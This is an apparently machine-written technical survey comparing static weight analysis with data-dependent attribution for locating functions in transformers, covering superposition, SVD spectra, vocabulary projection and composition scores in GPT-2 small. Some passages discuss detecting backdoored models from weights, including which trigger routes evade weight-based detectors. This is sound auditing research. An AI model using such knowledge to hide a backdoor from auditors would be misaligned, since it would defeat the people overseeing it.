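# Static weight analysis and data-dependent attribution as ways of locating functions in neural networks

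## What do the two kinds of method look at when they locate a function?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Engineers design a network's training procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the resulting gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Much of the field's work is locating functions. A researcher notices that a model can do something, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence, and looks for the part of the model that does it.

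Static weight analysis looks for structure in a network's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that stay the same for every input. It doesn't require running the network. Data-dependent attribution runs the network on chosen inputs and attributes the output to parts of the network, using the activations, which are the intermediate results computed for each input. The difference matters most to an auditor concerned about behaviour that no test has yet triggered, such as a backdoor that appears only when a particular input is present. The auditor has every weight from the start but sees only the activations that the chosen inputs produce.

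### Inside a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformer language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these models in terms that much later work uses. At every token position the model has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer multiplies this vector by a matrix to extract information, computes something from it, and adds the result to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

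Attention heads move information from one position to another. Leaving out a scaling factor, the output of a head at position i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV · xⱼ, with Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(xᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ),

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The query-key (QK) matrix W_QK determines how much position i draws from position j. The output-value (OV) matrix W_OV determines what the head then adds to the stream. Both matrices are products of fixed weights, so anyone can inspect them without a text. The attention pattern A is an activation, and there is a different one for every text.

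The other main component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately and consists of neurons. In the simplest version, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and applies a function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by the result and adds the product to the stream. Because every layer takes its input from the same stream and adds its output to it, multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting weights virtual weights.

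### More concepts than dimensions

Heads and neurons are units of the architecture, and a concept doesn't have to correspond to a single head or neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has at most n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then interfere slightly, so when one is active, others look slightly active too.

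The smallest demonstration in "Toy Models of Superposition" compresses five features into two dimensions and then applies a ReLU. When all five features are usually present, training gives the two most important ones a direction each and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, four of them fit, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, all five fit, as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a feature active at strength 1 produces readings of about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the two far corners. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset can remove the 0.31. The scheme fails when several features are active together, so it is useful only for rare ones. Transformers stand to benefit from it because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

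Researchers disagree about how far superposition explains why real networks are hard to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence, which came from an image model with architectural faults. Results from language models point the same way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features researchers extract by training a second model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at each step in one large model raised its loss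 (prediction error) by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) held the rise in loss at 2.9% across 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. So single neurons may well be readable, even though the full list behind one prediction is far too long to read. If they are readable, static analysis benefits, because neurons, unlike learned features, come with the weights.

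### Stored, necessary, sufficient

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), one of several works on whether mechanistic explanations are unique, divides such an explanation into what the algorithm is and where in the network it sits. "Where" can mean the component that stores the function, in the sense that training changed that component's own weights to produce it. It can also mean a component that is necessary, so that the function fails without it, or one that is sufficient, so that supplying its activation produces the function where it was missing.

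A component can be sufficient for a function without being necessary, and vice versa. If a network contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer when either works, each circuit is sufficient but not necessary. If it gives the right answer only when both work, each is necessary but not sufficient alone. Researchers often confuse the two when interpreting activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run into another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that they often describe a successful patch as having found "the" mechanism, when the experiment has shown only one sufficient way of changing the output.

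A component can pass both tests without storing the function, because it may only gather or amplify a signal that other components produced. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, took a base model and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and copied the weights of single components from the tuned model into the base model. The components that likely store the new ability were in early layers, while heads in the middle layers collected and routed their output. An auditor who wants to delete a function therefore needs to find the components that store it, but the routing heads may be more useful for monitoring it at run time.

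### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

One task recurs throughout this literature. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to ...", a language model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues named this task indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and published a circuit of 26 attention heads for it in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use the task because the right answer is a single token and the names and places are easy to vary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it as a test case.

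Solving the task takes three steps: finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining one. Roughly, different heads perform different steps.

- Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and add a signal that the name is a repeat. Induction Heads supply much the same signal by another route, with help from Previous Token Heads.
- S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that later heads give to "John".
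- Name Mover Heads attend to the name that remains, "Mary", and raise its logit.
- Negative Name Mover Heads push the logit of the same name down. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedges against confident mistakes.
- Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying if the Name Movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues measure success by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 generated sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. To test whether the circuit was sufficient, they replaced the activations of all heads outside it with averages from sentences that name three different people. The circuit kept 87% of the difference. They left the MLP layers intact, so that figure covers only attention.

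Testing whether parts are necessary gives quite different results. Knocking out all the Name Mover Heads at once reduced the difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. Similarly, removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those layers together left the model unable to do the task. A search that knocks out one part at a time would therefore have classed most of them as irrelevant.

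Wang and colleagues also looked at what some of the weights store. When they passed name tokens through the OV matrix of each Name Mover Head, the same name was among the top five logits over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They did not have time to run comparable checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. The circuit is therefore mostly a data-dependent finding, and it rests on 15 sentence templates. In sentences that mention "Mary" a second time, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, and the S-Inhibition Heads attended to the extra "Mary", which the published account does not cover.

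### A unit that ordinary inputs never reach

A network of two units makes the problem of coverage exact:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 10)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
y = 5·h₁ + 0.5·h₂

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1 on all ordinary inputs. Then x₁ − 10 is always negative, h₁ is always zero, and the output is half of x₂. Deleting unit 1 changes nothing on these inputs, although its output weight is ten times that of unit 2. The slope of y with respect to x₁ is also zero, so a gradient-based method attributes none of the output to unit 1. Testing more inputs from the same range would give the same result. But if x₁ = 12 and x₂ = 1, unit 1 supplies 10 of the output's 10.5.

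Someone who reads the weights can see the 5 and the threshold at 10, but not whether x₁ ever gets that high. If x₁ is a proportion, it cannot, so unit 1 never activates and a ranking by weight would wrongly put it first. If a user can set x₁ freely, they can use unit 1 to take over the output. The question is harder in a deep network, because earlier layers compute x₁ and the analyst has to work out which values those layers can produce.

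### Grades of dependence on data

Static weight analysis and data-dependent attribution are two ends of a scale, and a method's place on it depends on the evidence it uses. Even a search over weights can use plenty of data. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes a large body of work that looks for functions among a model's parameters. A common test in this work is to disturb a parameter and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

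Purely static methods use only the weights as evidence. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the QK and OV matrices of models with a single attention layer to find which word pairs each head favours. They could also find errors this way. For example, a head that promotes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also promote "keep ... in bay".

A method can also compare the model with a trusted reference model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, to find the neurons behind trained-in behaviours. The comparison can reveal only what changed since the reference, so the reference must not already contain the behaviour being sought.

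Further along, some methods scale the weights by activation statistics. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, multiply the virtual weight Vᵢⱼ from feature i to feature j by the average activation of i, counting only the cases where j is active too:

Vᵢⱼ × E[1(aⱼ > 0) · aᵢ].

A connection between features that never fire together drops to zero, however large its weight. At the far end are methods that work with activations on chosen inputs, such as ablation, activation patching, and the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw for one prompt at a time. The two-unit network shows what each grade can pick up:

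| Evidence | Result for unit 1, with ordinary inputs between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Weights alone | Output weight 5, threshold at x₁ = 10; no word on whether x₁ gets there |
| Weights plus a trusted reference model | A large difference if the reference lacks the unit, none if it has the same unit |
| Weights scaled by activation statistics | 5 × 0 = 0 |
| Activations on chosen inputs | No effect, unless somebody chooses an input with x₁ above 10 |

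Many methods belong to more than one of these grades. The copying test on the Name Mover Heads takes the OV matrix from the weights but feeds it vectors from a run of the model. Virtual weights between learned features are products of fixed matrices, but the features come from a second model trained on activations. A concept absent from the text that produced those activations may have no feature, and so no virtual weight to inspect.

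## What do the size and spectrum of a weight matrix reveal?

Static analysis can start with a single matrix, without considering what it connects to. The matrix's size is one number, and its spectrum is a list, often several hundred numbers long, of how strongly it stretches different input directions.

### Size as evidence

The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Ranking heads or neurons by norm assumes that components with large weights do more, but large weights only make a large effect possible. Small weights do limit the effect. A matrix's largest stretching factor caps the length of its output for an input of a given length, and most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer. A neuron whose input and output weights are all tiny therefore adds almost nothing to the stream on any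 input, which testing could not establish because it covers only some inputs.

The total size of a model's weights has been a poor detector of hidden behaviour. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to tell backdoored toy transformers of about 2,000 parameters from clean ones. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The total norm of the weights scored between 0.40 and 0.60, depending on the kind of backdoor. A statistic built from the value and output matrices reached 0.93 when the backdoor ran through those matrices, but fell to 0.52 when the trigger bypassed them and to 0.45 when the attacker accepted a weaker backdoor.

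Weight statistics can predict the accuracy of a network as a whole. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small image classifiers with 4,970 weights each, varying the learning rate, the initial weights and other settings. For each of the four layers, they took the mean, variance and five percentiles of the weights and of the biases separately, which makes 56 numbers per network. For classifiers trained on grayscale photographs, a predictor given only these numbers explained 98.4% of the variance in test accuracy.

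That result doesn't show which components perform which functions, because the prediction is a single accuracy for the whole network. Randomly shuffling the weights within each layer would leave their means, variances and percentiles unchanged, and therefore the predicted accuracy too, but the network would almost certainly stop working. The statistics are informative only among trained networks, where certain weight distributions are associated with successful training runs, and Unterthiner and colleagues limit their claim to such networks.

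### One function, many sizes

There is a more basic problem with ranking by size: the same function can have weights of very different sizes. For a ReLU neuron with input weights a and output weights b, and any positive number c,

b · ReLU(a · x) = (b/c) · ReLU(c·a · x),

because ReLU(c·z) = c · ReLU(z) when c is positive. If the neuron has a bias, it needs the same factor c. The norms change and the function doesn't.

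In the two-unit network, unit 1 contributes 5 · ReLU(x₁ − 10) to the output and unit 2 contributes 0.5 · ReLU(x₂). Multiplying unit 1's input weight and bias by c = 50 and dividing its output weight by 50 changes its contribution to 0.1 · ReLU(50x₁ − 500). This has the same value for every x₁, but unit 1's output weight falls from ten times that of unit 2 to a fifth of it. The product of unit 1's input and output weights is 5 in both versions, so a ranking of units should use this product.

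Attention heads have even more freedom. The value matrix W_V compresses the residual stream into a short vector, of 64 numbers in GPT-2 small, and the output matrix W_O expands that vector again. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M,

(W_O · M⁻¹)(M · W_V) = W_O · W_V.

Someone could change both matrices drastically without changing what the head does, so researchers analyze the product OV, and likewise the product QK instead of the query and key matrices separately. Training doesn't pick c or M arbitrarily, though. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours splits in which the two factors are about equal in size. Norms in a trained network are therefore more informative than the algebra guarantees, but how much more depends on how the developer trained it. GPT-2's neurons also use GELU, whose output doesn't scale exactly with its input as ReLU's does, so rescaling one of these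 neurons would change what the network computes.

### Splitting a matrix into directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by the singular value σᵢ, and produces the result along uᵢ. The v directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u directions. By custom the singular values run from largest to smallest, and their squares add up to the square of the Frobenius norm. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies this to the OV matrices of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One vector of each pair gives a direction the head takes from the stream, and the other gives the direction it adds in response. (That paper multiplies in the opposite order, so its u and v swap roles.)

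The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 rows and 768 columns but a rank of at most 64, because everything passes through the 64-number bottleneck. Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers also use an effective rank, which discounts directions with small singular values. One common definition converts the singular values into shares pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ and computes exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). This gives 2 for two equal singular values and about 1.75 for singular values of 3 and 1. A matrix with a low effective rank does most of its stretching in a few directions, which makes it easier to inspect, but the effective rank doesn't identify what those directions represent.

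SVD also works poorly when features are in superposition. In the pentagon example from "Toy Models of Superposition", five features share two dimensions. SVD of the matrix that writes them returns two directions at right angles, but no two of the features are at right angles, so at most one direction can line up with a feature. The two singular values are also equal, at about 1.58, so any rotation of the directions gives an equally valid decomposition. Real matrices have a milder version of this ambiguity when singular values are nearly equal, because a small change to the weights can then thoroughly mix their directions.

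### When the weaker direction carries the output

A singular value measures how strongly a matrix would stretch an input along a given direction. How much output results also depends on how much the inputs vary along it. The variance of the output along uᵢ is σᵢ² times the variance of the input along vᵢ. Take a matrix with singular values 3 and 1, whose inputs vary little along the first direction and a lot along the second:

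| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 3 | 1 |
| Share of the squared norm | 90% | 10% |
| Variance of the inputs | 0.01 | 4 |
| Variance of the output | 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Share of the output's variance | about 2% | about 98% |

Compressing this matrix by deleting its smaller singular value would remove nearly everything it does on these inputs. An auditor might still care about the larger singular value, since an unusual input with a value of 5 along direction 1 would produce an output of 15.

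Real transformers contain such directions. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares the spectrum of trained weights with that of a random matrix. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, m ≤ n, and entries of standard deviation σ, nearly all singular values fall between σ√n · (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n · (1 + √(m/n)). Values outside these limits are a sign of learning. In an MLP matrix four times as long as it is wide, the limits are 0.5 and 1.5 times σ√n, so a singular value can fall below the range as well as above it. In a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so singular values can only fall outside the range by being too large.

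In BERT, Pythia and Llama, three language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the query matrices had large outliers among their singular values, and several MLP matrices had both large and small outliers. To test whether these outliers mattered, Staats and colleagues ran text through the models and computed the directions along which activations vary. Those directions overlapped strongly with the singular vectors of the outliers, including the small ones, and much less with the vectors in between. The researchers then removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of one type in Pythia. Removing the largest tenth raised the model's prediction error the most, but in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle.

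Small singular values matter more after fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions didn't reduce accuracy, but deleting the same tenth afterward reduced it sharply. The later conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* ranks the smallest tenth as high as third of the ten groups in influence after fine-tuning. A developer who compresses a model by dropping its weakest directions could therefore remove some of its safety training, although the experiment tested question answering, not safety. If fine-tuning affects weak directions, it also makes sense to examine the spectrum of the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, instead of the spectrum of the full matrix.

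The spectra of the attention-output matrices mostly stayed within the limits expected of random matrices, and deleting parts of these matrices did comparatively little harm. Those heads may still have learned a lot, because only the OV product has a definite spectrum and the structure may be in the value matrix. Pythia's training is consistent with this. In the layer that Staats and colleagues followed, the attention-output matrix aligned with the activations early on and then lost much of that alignment, while the query, key and value matrices became more aligned. They interpret this as information moving between matrices.

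A matrix that looks random can also be essential to a network. In a small image classifier, the same team froze the first two layers at their random starting values and trained the rest, and the network reached 46% accuracy. When they removed singular values making up 80% of the total in those two layers, accuracy fell to chance. A fully trained version of the network kept about 50% after the same treatment. The frozen layers had learned nothing, but the network still depended on their fine detail. A spectrum can be evidence of where training changed the weights, but it is a poor guide to what can be removed without harming the network.

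### Reading weights as words

Strengths don't reveal content. To find out what a direction stands for, researchers often multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the model's final state, and list the tokens with the highest scores. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this vocabulary projection to all the weights of the GPT-2 models. For an OV matrix, the score

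e_jᵀ · W_OV · e_i

estimates how much attending to token i raises token j, where e_i and e_j are the tokens' embedding vectors. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so one head has about 2.5 billion such scores, and the team inspected the top 50. Some heads paired words by gender or geography, others by spelling or by parts of words. But the team picked the heads by hand from the 384 in GPT-2 medium, so the examples show that readable heads exist and leave open how common they are.

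Dar and colleagues compared the top 100 tokens of each MLP neuron's input weights with the top 100 tokens of its output weights. The two lists shared 15 or more tokens in only about 5% of neurons, and the published examples, on topics such as months and organs of the body, come from that 5%. This figure shows how selective the examples are, though it isn't an exact count of readable neurons, since a neuron might respond to one topic and promote another. The team also ran 60 film reviews through the model. The top tokens of the most active weight vectors covered the top tokens of the resulting hidden state better than they covered those of a randomly chosen hidden state, so the projections do reflect something the model computes.

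In 2022 Millidge and Black proposed projecting a weight matrix's top singular vectors, rather than single neurons or the whole matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) covers this approach alongside the work of Dar and colleagues. How well it works depends heavily on depth. *Traveling Words* (2023) applied it to both sides of the OV matrices and found no interpretable heads in layer 0 and one in layer 5, related to politics and chemistry. In layer 11 most heads were interpretable, including one whose directions mostly matched jobs and industries.

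The likely reason is that the method assumes intermediate states use the same directions for the same words as the final state does. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability, lists this assumption as the method's main limitation. It is reasonable for late layers, which write almost directly to the output, but early layers may write information for later layers to use, in directions that match no word. Some researchers train a translator for each layer to correct for this, but a translator learns from activations, so the analysis is no longer purely static.

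The type of matrix also matters. Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 on film reviews and projected the weight changes onto the vocabulary. Words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence" appeared in the changes to the query, key and value matrices and the MLP input weights, but not in the changes to the attention-output matrix or the MLP output weights. This is odd, because those last two write to the residual stream.

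The unembedding matrix's outputs are already token scores, so they don't need to be translated into tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) takes the SVD of this matrix and lists the top tokens for each singular vector, which requires only the matrix and the tokenizer. The lists show which groups of tokens the model can promote together, but not when it would do so, because that depends on the hidden state produced by all the earlier layers.

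### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Singular directions can also serve as the parts of a circuit. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits heads and MLPs into singular directions and finds separate computations within a single head, on tasks that include indirect object identification. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) splits MLP matrices in a similar way, then ranks the parts by how strongly an input activates them and how much they support a chosen token. The ranking therefore depends on data, although the split uses only the weights. A practical drawback is that singular vectors are dense. In GPT-2 small, one singular direction of an MLP output matrix connects to all 3,072 neurons and all 768 dimensions of the residual stream.

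*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives up exactness to get fewer connections, approximating W by a product AB of two matrices in which most entries are zero. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that takes input from a few dimensions and writes to a few others. Unlike singular vectors, the units needn't be perpendicular. In a test on one GPT-2 matrix, exact SVD and an exact split along random directions both needed more connections than the sparse units to account for the same behaviour. The advantage was less consistent when the comparison counted units instead of connections, and the exact splits were competitive on the indirect object task.

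By default, the method chooses A and B to reproduce the matrix's outputs on sample activations. A data-free variant chooses them to reproduce the weights. With 75% fewer nonzero entries than the original matrix, the data-free variant had a relative error of 0.366 in the weights, against 0.415 for the default, but the default kept the model's predictions closer to the original. As with the 3-and-1 matrix, fitting the weights treats all directions alike, while fitting activations reserves the limited nonzero entries for the directions that inputs use. On a task of completing Python documentation, three of the data-free units still retained 96% of the score, though Yan and colleagues needed task examples to identify them.

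They also used the weights to pick out interactions inside attention heads. For a query unit a and a key unit b, the contribution to the attention score between positions t and u is

z_a(t) · z_b(u) · γ_ab, with γ_ab = (w_a · w_b) / √64,

where z_a and z_b are the units' activations and w_a and w_b are the directions they write. The coefficient γ is static. In each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the team took the 16 query units and 16 key units with the largest write norms, computed γ for all 256 pairs and kept the five strongest. (Composition scores apply a similar comparison of directions to components in different layers.) They then ran the five pairs from every head on three prompts, 2,160 checks in all.

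The clearest response came from one pair in head 3 of layer 9, on the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked". The pair lowered attention to the first word, "When", and raised it to most later words. Removing the query unit, number 266, moved attention back to "When", as expected from the pair's contributions. One attention probability changed by 0.775. The attention patterns before and after the removal had a KL divergence of 2.496, where zero means two probability distributions are identical and larger values mean they differ more. Replacing the original weights with sparse factors had caused a divergence of only 0.0405, so a poor approximation doesn't explain the effect.

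Yan and colleagues describe this as a single selected case, so it shows only that screening static coefficients can lead to a unit that affects attention. Estimating how often it does would require the success rate over all 2,160 checks and the rate for randomly chosen pairs. The ablation also measured only the attention pattern of one head, not the model's next-word prediction.

The screen also depended on data and had the scaling problem. Its units came from replacements for all 48 attention and MLP matrices, which the team had fitted using activations from about 4 million tokens of text. The paper acknowledges that sparse factorisations have their own rescaling symmetry: multiplying a column of A by 10 and dividing the matching row of B by 10 leaves AB unchanged. This would cut the unit's write norm, and every γ involving the unit, to a tenth. A ranking that multiplied each write norm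 by the norm of the matching input weights would be unaffected by this rescaling.

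## Can a circuit be read from how the weights connect?

A circuit consists of components and the connections between them, and the spectrum of a single matrix can't reveal those connections. Static methods look for them by treating components as nodes in a graph and using the weights to calculate the strength of the link between each pair. In a transformer, every component writes to the same residual stream, so the strength of a link depends on how much of one component's output a later component reads.

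### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues measure this with the composition score. If the earlier component writes through a matrix W and the later one reads through a matrix R, the score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. The score is 0 if the reader ignores everything the writer writes, and 1 if both use a single direction and it is the same one. For attention heads, W is the earlier head's OV matrix. Rescaling a head's value and output matrices against each other therefore doesn't affect the score, and dividing by the norms removes the overall size of both matrices.

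An earlier head can influence a later one in three ways, each with its own R:

- Q-composition (R = W_QKᵀ) changes the later head's query, which determines what it looks for. In the IOI circuit, S-Inhibition Heads influence Name Mover Heads this way.
- K-composition (R = W_QK) changes the keys, which determine how each position looks to the later head. Induction Heads depend on this. After the text "A B ... A", an Induction Head attends to B, because a Previous Token Head has marked B's position with the information that A came before it.
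- V-composition (R = W_OV) changes the content that the later head moves. Duplicate Token Heads pass their signal to S-Inhibition Heads this way.

In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found strong K-composition between a Previous Token Head and the Induction Heads. A bug in their code had hidden some other links, which they added in a correction.

### How much overlap is chance?

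Two random directions in a space of d dimensions are rarely exactly perpendicular, so unrelated components also get a score above zero. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (not the Wang of the IOI circuit), derived the chance level exactly. Let pₖ be the share of the reader's squared norm that belongs to its k-th singular direction, and qₗ the same for the writer's l-th direction. If θₖₗ is the angle between the two directions,

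C² = Σₖₗ pₖ · qₗ · cos²θₖₗ.

If either matrix is randomly rotated, each cos² averages 1/d. C² weights these terms by shares that add up to 1, so it also averages 1/d, whatever the singular values are. In GPT-2 small, where d = 768, this corresponds to a score C of about 0.036.

Comparing scores with chance rules out few connections, though. Wang scored every pair of components in seven models and found that 70–89% of head pairs were far from the chance level, some above and some below. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so even 70% would leave over 6,600 pairs for each kind of composition. Training clearly arranges the heads relative to one another, but an analyst still needs a way to choose among thousands of significant links.

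### A reader with two directions

The composition score can also be low for a pair that communicates well. In a two-dimensional stream, for example, the writer W = diag(1, 0) writes only along the first dimension. The table compares four readers for this writer. Its last column gives the highest score among each reader's singular components, scored separately.

| Reader | Composition score | Highest score after splitting |
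|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| diag(0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| diag(1, 3) | 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 | 1 |
| diag(0.01, 3) | about 0.003 | 1 |

The reader diag(1, 3) picks up the written direction as strongly as diag(1, 0) does. But it responds three times as strongly to the other direction, which increases the norm in the denominator and lowers the score to 0.32. That is below chance, which is about 0.71 in two dimensions. Splitting the reader into diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 3) gives the first part a score of 1 again. In a real head, which has up to 64 directions, a signal that uses only one of them can score low for the same reason.

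The last row shows a drawback of splitting. Dividing by a component's norm cancels its singular value, so a direction that the reader barely amplifies gets the same score as one it amplifies strongly. The split score therefore shows which directions line up, but an analyst has to check separately how strongly the matrix amplifies them.

### Recovering the IOI links

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried both versions on GPT-2 small. Earlier experiments had established which of the model's heads interact in the IOI task. With the plain composition score, interacting pairs didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. The researchers then split one head of each pair into its singular components, writing 8.6.2 for component 2 of head 6 in layer 8, counting from zero.

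The split made the links much clearer. Component 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for its head when paired with the Name Mover Head 9.9. Each of the other S-Inhibition Heads also had a dominant component, and the Duplicate Token Head 3.0 had two that fed into S-Inhibition Heads. K-composition between the Previous Token Head 4.11 and the Induction Head 5.5 showed no such outlier.

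Merullo and colleagues tested the components by setting their singular values to zero and running the edited model. They measured an inhibition score, the share of head 9.9's attention that goes to "Mary" minus the share that goes to the first "John". Removing the top-scoring component of one S-Inhibition Head generally lowered this score by 7–14%, although removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect. When they kept only the component picked out by composition in each S-Inhibition Head, the score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the component with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04, so choosing by singular value alone would have picked the wrong directions.

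The score did not show what the components carry, and finding out required running the model. When the team replaced a head's output with a multiple of its component's direction, they could make head 9.9 avoid either the first or the second name, regardless of which names the sentence used, so the component passes on a position.

To recover more of the circuit, the team started from 7.9.6, the dominant component of an S-Inhibition Head. They scored how strongly earlier heads write to this component and later heads read from it. Heads from the published circuit stood out, and more clearly than when heads were not split into components. This is a success for static analysis, but the starting point came from a circuit that other researchers had found by running the model. Without that circuit, an analyst would have had to choose a starting point from 144 × 64 = 9,216 components. Merullo and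 colleagues also judged the match by eye and reported no hit or false-alarm rates.

### New links into head 9.9

The same method can propose links that nobody has reported. Merullo and colleagues looked for components that compose strongly with the query side of head 9.9 and found four in heads outside the published circuit: 6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0. The last had the highest score of any head. They then ran GPT-2 on web text to see what these heads attend to. Head 6.2 had no readable pattern, while head 8.3 often attended to words that could plausibly come next. Further checks concentrated on 8.3:

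| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does head 8.3 copy the word it attends to? | In 0% of cases, compared with 100% for head 9.9 |
| Does removing 8.3.0 weaken inhibition on the IOI task? | The inhibition score falls by less than 0.01 |
| Does head 8.3 prefer nouns that fit the verb, such as "pork" after "eating"? | About 35% of its attention goes to a fitting noun and 5% to an unfitting one, over 84 pairs |
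| Does adding 8.3.0's output direction to the stream draw head 9.9 to the same word? | Attention rises from 9% to 12% on average, inconsistently across examples |

The strongest static link into head 9.9 thus had almost no effect on the task for which that head is best known. The third check supports the idea that head 8.3 finds relevant words, but it doesn't involve head 9.9. Only the last check tests whether the link moves attention toward those words. Its effect was small and required a multiplier of −1,000, ten times the largest value the team tried when exploring the inhibition components on a different task. One reason they offer for the inconsistency is that, for a phrase such as "the corridor", head 8.3 attends to the last word, while head 9.9 would have to start copying at the first. The composition score did find a head worth examining, but the link's function remains unsettled.

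A further problem is that many newer models encode position by rotating queries and keys before comparing them (rotary position embeddings), so no single QK matrix applies to all pairs of positions. Merullo and colleagues suggest scoring the query and key matrices separately but did not try it.

### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, do use the separate matrices. They object that the composition score puts too much weight on directions with large singular values, and they compare only the spaces that the matrices span. In GPT-2 small, a head's output matrix can write anywhere in a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, and a later head's query matrix reads from another. The projection kernel is

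PK = Σᵢ cos²θᵢ = ‖UᵀU′‖²,

where the columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. If two subspaces share exactly 10 directions and are otherwise at right angles, PK is 10. Identical subspaces score 64, and random ones average 64²/768 ≈ 5.3.

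In the two-dimensional example, this kind of measure treats diag(1, 3) and diag(0.01, 3) alike, because both readers span the whole plane. It therefore fixes the dilution of the composition score, but, as with splitting, a direction that the head hardly uses counts as much as its main one.

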